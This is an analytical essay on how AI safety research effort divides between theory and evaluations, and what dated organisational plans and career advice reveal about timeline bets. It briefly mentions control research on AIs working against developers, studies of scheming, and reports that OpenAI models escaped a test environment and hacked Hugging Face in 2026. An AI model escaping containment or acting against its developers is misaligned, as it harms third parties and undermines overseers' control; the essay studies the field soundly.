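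The evaluations group has twelve agendas and 183 papers. The largest agenda, with 57 papers, is a collection of red-teaming work, in which researchers attack models to find weaknesses. Ten of the agendas have closed FTE ranges, which add up to between 161 and 490. The other two, red-teaming and capability evaluations, are listed only as "100+". The total is therefore at least 361, or at least 690 if every closed range is at its upper end.

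| Unit | Theory | Evaluations | Evaluations for each unit of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas | 9 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Papers | 65 | 183 | 2.8 |
| FTEs | 14–73, with one agenda blank | At least 361 | About 5 to 50 or more |

The lower FTE ratio divides the smallest figure for evaluations by the largest for theory, and the upper ratio divides the largest for evaluations by the smallest for theory. Neither extreme is likely, since all the guesses in a group would have to be wrong in the same direction. If we use the midpoint of each closed range and 100 for each open-ended one, the ratio is about 12 to 1.

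The blank matters because the theory total is so small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists three active agent foundations groups with 8 FTEs in total. Adding those would raise the theory total to between 22 and 81. The lower ratio would hardly change, at 4.5 to 1, but the upper ratio would fall from about 50 to 1 to about 31 to 1. If the review missed a few theorists, including them could change the upper estimate substantially, while adding a few missed evaluators would make no noticeable difference.

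The same list also counts staff by organisation, which allows a separate check. Its three evaluation organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute) have 100 FTEs in total. The agent foundations groups and the Alignment Research Center, which also does theory, have 12. The ratio is about 8 to 1, well within the range. But this method puts everyone at an organisation into one category. The AI Security Institute also works on asymptotic guarantees, so some of its theorists are counted as evaluators.

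The ratio is much lower in papers than in FTEs, partly because theorists publish more items per person. Leaving out agent foundations, theory has 55 papers from 14–73 FTEs, or between 0.8 and 4 per FTE, while evaluations have at most 0.5. Many of the items counted as theory papers are forum posts, and one of the ten under agent foundations is a retrospective on a fellowship. The evaluation list has similar items, including a funder's call for proposals, but it also has large experiments with many authors. Measuring effort by papers would therefore overestimate how many people work on theory.

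### Double counting and missing work

People and work can appear under several of the review's agendas, according to its *Methodology* page. This helps readers find everything on a topic, but it inflates totals. Petri, an auditing tool, appears three times among the evaluation papers, twice under the same agenda. So does *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on whether models would act against the organisations that deploy them. At least ten of the 183 entries are repeats. Removing them lowers the ratio only from 2.8 to 2.7, so double counting is a minor problem for papers.

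Double counting is probably a bigger problem for people than for papers. METR's researchers appear under general AGI metrics, capability evaluations and autonomy evaluations, each with its own FTE estimate. The review lists the same ten names and the same 30–60 FTEs for two interpretability agendas. In theory, Abram Demski works on both agent foundations and tiling agents, and John Wentworth on both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. If the 361 evaluation FTEs were all different people, they would make up about 60% of the 600 or so researchers in the usual estimate of the technical field, leaving implausibly few for interpretability, control and everything else. Dividing each person's time among agendas so that it adds up to one FTE, and giving each paper one main agenda, would correct this.

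Missing work is harder to correct for. The compilers tried to include early-stage research but admit they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. They searched preprints for terms such as "AI alignment", followed about 120 known researchers and went through the field's two main forums. They began with more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. A theorist who has spent three years trying to state a problem properly may have nothing for them to find, and such people are more likely to be doing work that would pay off late.

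But the review also misses unpublished work for early arrival. It relies on public information, so it leaves out whatever AI companies do internally to monitor and contain their own models. It also excludes policy, strategy and most security work, much of which aims at the next few years. The review therefore undercounts work for both early and late arrival, and no one has measured which undercount is larger. The compilers warn readers not to conclude much from an omission.

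The review also contains plain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, pointed out that the three papers listed under its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work. This would not change the number of papers, but it could distort the results if coders judged papers by their titles.

### Why theory is a poor stand-in for late payoff

Comparing theory with evaluations would reveal something about timeline bets only if theory produced useful results late and evaluations produced them early. But several theory agendas, including "other corrigibility" and "asymptotic guarantees", could produce something useful well before 2030. Researchers on the first assume that companies will build AGI with something like today's methods, and they want to design tripwires that would catch a model misbehaving. Researchers on the second want to strengthen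 safety cases, the structured arguments that a developer makes for why a system is safe to use, partly because full formal verification may be too hard.

Some work outside the theory group would also pay off late. The review has a separate group for safety by construction, which means designing new kinds of AI that people could trust because of how they are built. It contains brain-like AGI safety, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that model the world without pursuing goals. None of these fits easily into an existing language model, so a coder could reasonably say that all three need more than five years.

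Suppose a coder removes two of the nine agendas in the late group, "other corrigibility" and "asymptotic guarantees", and adds the three under "safety by construction". The total stays at 65 papers, because 13 are removed and 13 added. The FTE range rises from 14–73 to 20–168, mostly because guaranteed-safe AI has an estimate of 10–100. Evaluations staff then outnumber late-payoff staff by between about 2 and 35 to 1, down from between 5 and 50 to 1.

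People may also choose theory because they think alignment is very hard, regardless of when they expect AI to arrive. The compilers guessed how difficult alignment would have to be for each agenda to matter. They put six of the nine theory agendas in the worst case, where powerful AI systems seek power and deceive their developers from the start, and the other three in a pessimistic middle case. None is for the average case, whereas four of the evaluation agendas are. A researcher might therefore choose theory even if she expects AI soon, because she thinks nothing easier would work. An outsider who assumes that theory takes a long time to produce results would mistake her pessimism about alignment for a belief that AI will arrive late.

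Evaluations are also a poor proxy for early payoff, because many of them, like the quick projects in the earlier calculation, are useful whenever AI arrives. So even an accurate ratio of 12 to 1 would not mean that the field gives early arrival twelve times the weight of late arrival.

### Six years of conference papers

The review describes a single year, and a change over time can be more revealing. Silva and Oduro provide one, although they were studying whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They found no mention of Black communities in the abstracts of their 2,182 safety papers. To establish this, they also had to sort the papers by topic and year.

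The study covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, put each paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It was told to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because the next stage could remove mistakes. This produced 3,172 candidates for safety. Another version of the model, given longer instructions, then rejected papers that mentioned safety only in passing and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 one main topic from a list of 19.

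To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from another company, label samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases (kappa 0.89). They agreed on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed. They also agreed on broad topic groups in 85% of cases (kappa 0.83). One author then read the abstracts behind 131 disagreements on other labels and sided with the original label in 96 of them.

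These checks are better than most, but they are weakest where they matter for timeline bets. The human review did not cover topics, so the label "agent foundations" depends on two language models tending to agree. The review would also have missed any paper that both models got wrong. The instructions assigned learning theory to general machine learning, which may have excluded some safety theory from the start. An abstract about idealised learners might not mention safety, even if its author wrote the paper to advance it.

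The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of all accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. These percentages imply the following numbers of papers.

| Topic group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (55.9%) | About 417 (32.5%) |
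| Attacking, constraining and testing models | 6 (18%) | About 770 (60%) |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 34 | 1,282 |

The study found 37 papers on agent foundations over the six years. Subtracting the 6 and the 8 from the first and last years leaves 23 for the four years in between, so the conferences accepted about six a year throughout. Agent foundations' share fell sharply because the number of papers on other topics grew. There were as many papers on attacking, constraining and testing models as on agent foundations in 2020, but nearly a hundred times as many by 2025.

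The 2020 share is uncertain because it is based on so few papers. If the models mislabelled two of them, the true share could have been 12% or 24%. Silva therefore marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. But no plausible error in 2020 would reverse the decline, since the 2025 share is well under 2% even if the models missed half of that year's agent foundations papers.

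### What the share and the count imply

Work that might take decades to pay off has fallen from a sixth of published safety research to a negligible share. This suggests that the field is now betting more on early AI arrival.

Conferences accepted about two more papers on agent foundations in 2025 than in 2020, so there is no sign in these data that theorists gave up. They accepted 1,248 more safety papers overall, and the change in the field's average comes from newcomers working on other topics. Most newcomers probably never chose between theory and language models, since people trained in machine learning already knew how to experiment on models and had little reason to learn decision theory. The change in the average therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

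We can use the formulas for dividing effort to test whether beliefs alone could explain the change. Suppose, unrealistically, that agent foundations research is aimed at late arrival and all other safety research at early arrival. The ratio of late-arrival to early-arrival research was 6 to 28 in 2020 and 8 to 1,274 in 2025, a fall by a factor of 34. If returns are logarithmic, and leverage and tractability did not change, the perceived odds of late arrival must have fallen by the same factor. Someone who thought early and late arrival equally likely in 2020 would give late arrival a 3% chance in 2025.

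Few people in the field are that confident. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who favours work on early arrival, gives a 40% chance that the key decisions will come after 2036. If returns follow a square root, the factor shrinks to about 6 and the chance of late arrival becomes 15%, which is easier to believe but still low. Something other than beliefs about dates must have contributed. The obvious candidate is tractability, since few researchers could run experiments on a capable language model in 2020 and almost anyone could by 2025.

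The share is the right figure for describing where the field's effort goes, as long as it isn't treated as a forecast. The count is better for judging whether the field is hedged in Ord's sense, with somebody covering each plausible period, because the number of people testing chatbots doesn't affect whether six papers a year is enough to cover late arrival.

The count may also be too reassuring, because papers can keep appearing after people leave. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* records that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the centre of agent foundations, closed its technical research group in 2024. That group had 10 FTEs and the remaining agent foundations groups had 8 in total, so the field lost more than half its staff in a year. The conference papers show no sign of this decline. The analysis also lists a MIRI advocacy team of 5 that started the same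 year. People who decide that theory will not be ready in time might well turn to advocacy, so this looks more like a changed bet than anything in the conference data. But MIRI is only one organisation, and its staff numbers alone don't show why it changed course.

### What conferences miss

Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, which excludes much of the work on agent foundations, whose researchers often publish on forums. They counted eight conference papers from 2025, while the review counted 65 theory papers and posts from roughly the same year, although its theory group covers more topics.

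The conference study also found little work that prepares for early arrival. Control research assumes that an AI system may be working against its developers and looks for ways to get useful work from it anyway. It is among the clearest preparations for AI that arrives before anyone has solved alignment. The study found two papers with control as their main topic in six years, while the review lists 22 for a single year. The study also found only 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and one on biological risks. However, it excluded the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many evaluations appear.

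Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the remaining safety papers. Academic machine learning reviewers recognise these topics, and students can get results on them in time for a deadline. Conference papers therefore mainly show what happened when academic machine learning took up AI safety. They provide little evidence about the small groups preparing for AI within three years or in thirty.

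## Reading organisational plans that name a date

Groups preparing for AI within the next few years publish few conference papers, but some publish plans, which may include a year. The year is usually weak evidence of a timeline bet, because people name years for several reasons, most of which don't require them to expect AI by then.

### Grading a date

A scenario writer picks a year so that the story can have details. A manager sets a target year to make staff hurry. A conditional plan describes what people should do if AI arrives by a certain year, without claiming that it will. Occasionally an organisation gives up something, such as a research team, that it would badly need if AI arrived at a different time.

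| Grade | What the year means | What a change of mind would cost | Evidence of a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative scenario | When the story takes place | A new draft | Very weak |
| Target | When someone wants to finish | Some embarrassment | Weak |
| Conditional plan | An assumption | Almost nothing, until someone carries it out | Weak |
| Costly commitment | The arrival date for which an organisation has given up other options | People, time or knowledge that are hard to recover | Strong |

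An action is better evidence that an organisation believes in a date if it requires giving something up, because that discourages organisations that don't believe in the date. Suppose that 50 out of 100 organisations expect transformative AI by 2028. If 40 of these believers and 30 of the others would publish a target for 2028, an organisation with such a target has a 57% chance of being a believer (40 out of 70), only slightly above the 50% chance for any organisation. If 20 believers and only 2 of the others would close a long-term research programme, an organisation that closes one has a 91% chance of being a believer (20 out of 22). The numbers are invented, but real closures are probably also stronger evidence than real targets.

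An expensive commitment is evidence of a bet on an arrival date only if the choice depends on when AI arrives. A twenty-year lease is hard to escape, but an organisation needs offices whether AI comes in 2028 or 2040. It also matters whether the organisation did what it announced, because a promise of staff or computing power costs little until the organisation keeps it.

### AI 2027

The most widely misread date is probably the one in the title of *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, an AI company recklessly lets its systems improve themselves. In his Forethought essay, Ord reports that 2027 had become an illustrative early date by the time the group was writing the scenario. Many media outlets nevertheless presented it as a precise prediction. The mistake was easy to make because the writers had introduced the scenario as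 their best guess about what the next decade might look like, and readers could assume that this guess covered the timing as well as the events.

Anyone who takes the year in the title for Kokotajlo's median credits him with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. His later distribution, which has a median of 2030, implies a chance between 10% and 27%, so 50% is two to five times too high. The lower bound comes from his 80% interval, which runs from 2027 to some point after 2050 and leaves out 10% at each end. The upper bound is the chance he gives of arrival by 2028, his most likely year.

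Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who heard Kokotajlo explain the distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope people will treat it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 and worries that critics will then dismiss the wider community along with the scenario. An early date in a title therefore stakes some credibility on early arrival, even if the date was meant only as an illustration.

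The year 2027 has not yet begun, but *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the scenario *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. The post introduces the AI Futures Project's next work, Plan A, which starts from a similar situation and then describes the best course its writers can think of. Readers looking there for the group's expectations would have to separate the opening, which resembles a forecast, from the rest.

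### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence.

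OpenAI's announcement said that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive this decade, a much looser estimate than the 2027 goal might suggest. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that he wanted the four-year goal to be ambitious but achievable, and to produce something usable even if AI progressed very fast. He then worked backwards from mid-2027. The team would need to know which techniques to use by mid-2025 and have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year for the larger problem.

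Leike treated the schedule as flexible. The team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough. If no sufficiently capable model appeared within four years, he said, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to come sooner, the team would have to adapt. Because the plan needed AI that did not yet exist, its finishing date would move with the date that AI arrived. Readers can infer little from a project like that about when the people running it expect AI.

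The promise of computing power came closest to committing OpenAI to a real sacrifice, since chips used for safety research can't be used for products at the same time. But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, less than a year after announcing it with a four-year target.

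At the end of 2026, about seven months remain before the original deadline. OpenAI had said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it was solved. Nobody has met that test, although some researchers are close to convinced. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one who quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, and another who cut his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others, including MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear that there is too little time to learn from mistakes.

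Anthropic, the rival AI company where Leike now leads a research team, has built part of what he planned. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German magazine digital-magazin, describes a system that Anthropic reported in August 2026. The system searches the literature on a given kind of misbehaviour, proposes a way to train it out of a model, tests the proposal and keeps what works. It improved scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour tested without making the models less capable. This is close to the automated researcher Leike wanted by mid-2026, at least for problems that someone has already learned to measure.

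### OpenAI's dates for automating research

OpenAI's next dated goals were for building powerful AI. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called these goals the core thrust of the company's research programme.

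OpenAI met the first date. Its system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every eight hours of human work. The median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 worth a day at customer prices. Agents still seldom do the high-level planning that a legitimate researcher would presumably have to do.

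The March 2028 goal still stands. It is better evidence of what OpenAI expects than the 2023 target was, because the company has put much of its research behind it and met the intermediate date. But an organisation trying to build something by 2028, unlike one preparing for it, may choose an ambitious date because it helps to recruit staff or set priorities, and its work may make the date come true. Safety researchers can treat March 2028 as a reason to hurry, but the goal does not show how any of them have divided their effort.

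A miss in 2028 could mean that the research was harder than Altman thought, or that OpenAI slowed down on purpose. The company admits that it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI that then does the same. In 2026, it paused some of its training work after its models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

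### Anthropic's interpretability target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a 2027 goal for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. By then, it should reliably detect most problems in a model. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it would become something like a brain scan for AI. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

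The target is therefore at least three years earlier than the date by which he was confident of success, though a full brain scan may be harder to achieve than detecting most problems. He seems to have chosen the target by asking when the tool might be needed, which shows that he took arrival by 2027 seriously. But interpretability is an odd choice for someone betting only on 2027, since by his own estimate it would probably mature after that. He also wanted export controls on chips, partly because a lead of one or two years over China would let American companies spend some of that time on interpretability. He clearly didn't regard the arrival date as fixed, since he was trying to gain more time for the research.

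A goal of reliably detecting most model problems "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, so at the end of 2026 the deadline is either weeks or about a year away. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, calls interpretability an important part of how the company checks its models' alignment, and all the company's recent reports on new models include interpretability evidence. This is real progress, but interpretability does not yet reliably detect most problems.

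Researchers disagree about how much further there is to go. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes that such work is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes moving his team to problems where it can test its methods on today's models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, another Astral Codex Ten post, recounts how researchers mapped millions of concepts inside models, then found that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

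More recently, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one large language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important result but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. The 2027 target looks hard to reach, and Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 is still possible.

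Anthropic's roadmap also shows how easily a company can change a target. The roadmap describes dated goals as a "forcing function", a way to make departments coordinate. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic moved one security deadline from May to September, finished a project on automated attacks against its own safeguards ahead of its January 2027 deadline, and retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals were useful. It moved the security deadline to free people for other security work, so an outsider would have been wrong to read the delay as a sign of longer timelines.

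GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, distinguishes these goals in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the measures that Anthropic promises to take whatever its competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the whole policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it whenever it likes.

Apart from its targets, the roadmap says only one thing about timing, which is that Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then. It set the deadlines with early arrival in mind, but "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% one.

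### A plan for arrival by 2027

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) is a conditional plan. Hobbhahn, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice if doing so delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready. He defined AGI as an AI that could replace a top researcher at such a company without any loss.

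He cautiously assumes that interpretability and other alignment methods improve but never become reliable enough on their own, that the first AGI is still a transformer trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and that nobody is willing to stop racing. Under those conditions, he wants companies, at a minimum, to protect their models from theft and to make sure that the first AI able to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly working against them. Most of his recommendations use existing methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and restricting what it can do.

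Hobbhahn's median was also 2027, but his argument didn't depend on it. He thought that people with later medians should still give his timeline more than a 10% chance, and that this was reason enough to have a plan. A lower chance would also be enough. If a plan takes a week to write and would be worth a year of work if AI arrived by 2027, it is worth writing for anyone who thinks the chance of that is more than about 2%. A conditional plan therefore shows only that its author hasn't dismissed the date.

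Carrying out such a plan would be much stronger evidence. Hobbhahn thought every leading company should have a full team building monitors for its models. A company that moved its best people from slower research to such a team would be giving up progress on that research. Even then, it might not be betting on 2027 alone, because a good monitoring team could adapt its tools to later models. The parts of the plan that work only with today's kind of model, such as reading its reasoning in plain English, depend most on early arrival.

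Hobbhahn's schedule has held up well so far. For 2026 he predicted AI that could reliably complete eight-hour machine learning engineering tasks, and OpenAI's research intern can handle some tasks that take several days. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for signs of misconduct by people or models. This is close to the monitoring Hobbhahn wanted. His date for an AI that can fully replace a top researcher has not yet passed.

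### MIRI's change of course

MIRI made the change that would be hardest to reverse, but attached no deadline to it. After spending most of its history on alignment research, it decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication first. It closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and its end-of-year update describes the new teams it was setting up instead. MIRI could not easily rebuild the old team, since so few people do that kind of work.

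This is a major commitment, but it is hard to tell what date it assumes. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* includes a footnote about a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, or about 2038, partly because one person answered 52. MIRI did think AGI might be only a few years away, but its researchers' answers are inconsistent with betting everything on 2027.

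MIRI gave a different reason for the change. It thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before AI arrived, however hard people worked. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its leaders, also argued that people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent, then leave alignment to their smarter successors. Someone who believes that alignment needs another fifty years of research has reason to switch to advocacy whether she expects AI in 2030 or 2050. The closure is therefore strong evidence that MIRI expected AI to arrive before its research was ready, but it gives only an upper limit on the date, which depends on how hard MIRI thinks the problem is.

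Policy work also looked more tractable than before. After ChatGPT's release, MIRI's leaders were surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk of extinction. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. In the formula for dividing effort, k had risen for policy and fallen for research. Either change could have led MIRI to move staff from research to policy even if nobody's timeline had shifted, though GPT-4 did make some of the staff more pessimistic.

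The new strategy would also make little sense as a bet on very early arrival. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time", and governments usually need years to negotiate such an agreement. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who disagreed with the decision, doubted that regulation would have much success within one to three years. She thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, where its advantage lay in the medium to long term.

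At the end of 2026, governments have not agreed to a halt, and the poll's median date is still six years away. By its own account, MIRI has changed its main focus every three to seven years since about 2003, so a commitment that looks permanent may not last until the date it was meant for.

### Plans that work at any time

Some organisations decline to choose a date. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that it will come by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, in which the company could quickly put safety measures in place if it had to. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better one if it runs for longer.

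To be ready in any year, the company must have measures that fit that year's models. In 2025 that meant working on the models of the time, so Shah and colleagues focus on measures that developers can easily add to the current process of training and deploying models. In 2030 the same policy will mean working on that year's models. Someone convinced that AI will arrive next year would do much the same work, so outsiders who see only a single year's research can't tell this policy from a bet on early arrival, and can easily mistake it for one.

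Suppose a researcher gives early AI arrival a 20% chance, middle arrival 30% and late arrival 50%. She can develop a safety measure for current models and keep adapting it so that it helps whenever AI arrives, or she can start a slow project that will help only if AI arrives late. If upkeep takes little effort, she should choose the measure unless the slow project would do more than twice as much good in the late case. An outsider who saw her testing current models might conclude that she expects AI soon, although she thinks late arrival is most likely.

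A planner's response to a new generation of models is more informative. If she had planned for AI to arrive at any time, she would already have set aside effort to adapt her measure. A planner who wrote an emergency protocol for one company's current managers and models has set none aside, because she never expected to need it.

An anytime plan still involves a choice about timing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they aren't sure these would be ready in time, so they prefer less tidy methods that are available sooner. This suggests that they give early arrival at least some weight. They also leave the problems of much more powerful AI for later, because they assume that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps, which would give them a chance to test each step.

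Plans can also avoid naming a year by tying safety measures to capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that companies would agree not to train a model with certain dangerous abilities until they had the matching protections. Such a rule takes effect when companies are able to build such a model, whether in 2027 or 2040. Companies have to prepare early only if they think they are close to the threshold, so how fast they prepare is a better guide to their expectations than the rule.

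Anytime plans don't always concentrate on current models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combines a call for "anytime preparedness" with a long-term plan to build Scientist AI. It also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A coder who looked only at the long-term plan might wrongly classify the paper as a bet on late AI arrival.

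## Reading career advice

An organisation can prepare for several arrival dates at once, but a student has to decide how long to train before she starts work. Advice on that decision implies a view about when AI will arrive. Anyone who recommends six years of training must think there is a fair chance that AI will arrive late enough for the student to use what she learned.

### Adding up the years

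An outsider can estimate the horizon by listing the steps an adviser recommends, adding up the time until the person first does useful work, and asking which arrival dates would make the advice bad.

The total should include the wait for a programme to start. Many PhD programmes take applications around December and start the following autumn, so someone who applies in December 2026 can't begin until autumn 2027. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, says in its guide *AI safety technical research* that a PhD takes four to six years and that applicants may first need a year or two as research assistants. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has described one route into AI safety that takes about three months and another in which a graduate spends ten years working her way up in government.

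| Route, starting in December 2026 | Training ends | Bad advice if AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of study and applications, then a job | Spring 2027 | Late, if slower training would have achieved much more |
| The same, then a two-year fellowship | Spring 2029 | Before about 2029 |
| PhD | 2031–2033 | Before the early 2030s |
| Research assistant for a year or two, then a PhD | 2032–2035 | Before the early or mid-2030s |
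| Ten years of promotion in government | About 2037 | Before the late 2030s |

PhD students can do useful research before they graduate. Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) compares a PhD to an entry-level research job, often with a year or two of classes at the start in the United States. On that view, a student who starts in autumn 2027 could be doing useful research by 2028 or 2029. An outsider who counted the years to graduation would overestimate the time horizon behind the advice by several years.

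Advice to train for a long time is easier to interpret than advice to start work soon. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive in 2029 and that people can still affect the outcome has little reason to recommend training until 2033. A recommendation to start work in the spring makes sense for almost any arrival date, unless following it means giving up better training.

### 80,000 Hours' shift in 2025

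In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) said a central reason was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of the staff would not have predicted five years earlier. 80,000 Hours also thought that people had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that it could help more people do so. It had too few researchers and writers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

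It decided to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and to do less to build up effective altruism, the movement it grew out of, which aims to do as much good as possible. It set a much higher bar for new articles on other topics and a somewhat higher bar for advertising jobs in other fields. It also planned to do more headhunting and outreach, and to work faster.

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI in 2025, it kept its old articles and podcasts online, and its job board still listed some work outside AI. Its one-on-one advisers had already been favouring people interested in AI. It also went ahead with a general career guide for a commercial publisher, although its *Half-year update* mentions two new chapters on AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the 2030 date better explains why it narrowed its focus in 2025 than why it chose AI.

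80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet". The bet would probably turn out badly only if AGI arrived much later than 2030. If AGI arrived in 2034, the people 80,000 Hours had moved into AI safety would have had nine years to become useful. They would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2060, but the organisation would have neglected people working on other problems for decades.

A later edit supports this reading. Until January 2026, the strategy page referred to AGI by 2030, and it now says within the next decade. In a note, 80,000 Hours explains that it gives more probability to 2030–2035 than to the years before 2030, with less than half on either period. The strategy stayed the same when the forecast changed, so it can't have depended closely on 2030. The new wording may also reflect a temporary shift in opinion. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in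 2026?*, recounts that many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before, and that opinion was already shifting back early in 2026.

One reader of the announcement asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to its broader work if short timelines proved false, for example if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would have shown outsiders exactly which expectations the strategy rested on. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said more vaguely that it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI or about its own ability to help, and that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course.

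80,000 Hours again said it was open to changing its mind when it replied to another reader, Rocky, who wanted it to keep its broad programme and launch the AI work under another name. It said it would check how well the strategy was performing, whether it had unexpected downsides, and whether events matched its expectations. It also largely agreed with Rocky's point that if transformative AI were only five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics would need to do their best work immediately. An early date can therefore be a reason to stay in another field or to move into AI safety, depending on a person's existing skills.

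### One career and three timelines

Todd described three scenarios when he discussed career planning with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, today's methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

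Todd thinks that the same help has more effect if AI arrives early, but that most people will be able to help more if they have longer to prepare. He suggests that someone with ten years' experience and an influential government post might have ten or a hundred times as much effect as a new graduate. Weighing these, he concludes that people should generally plan for a date somewhat later than in the fastest scenario.

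Todd says the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of help. More precisely, if impact is ability multiplied by the value of help, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as the value of help is shrinking. That point may be far off for a student whose ability doubles every two years, and may already have passed for a senior official who is improving slowly. Todd therefore tells young people to lean towards the middle scenario and established people to concentrate on the fastest. An outsider who read only his advice to students would infer a later arrival date for AI than someone who read only his advice to officials.

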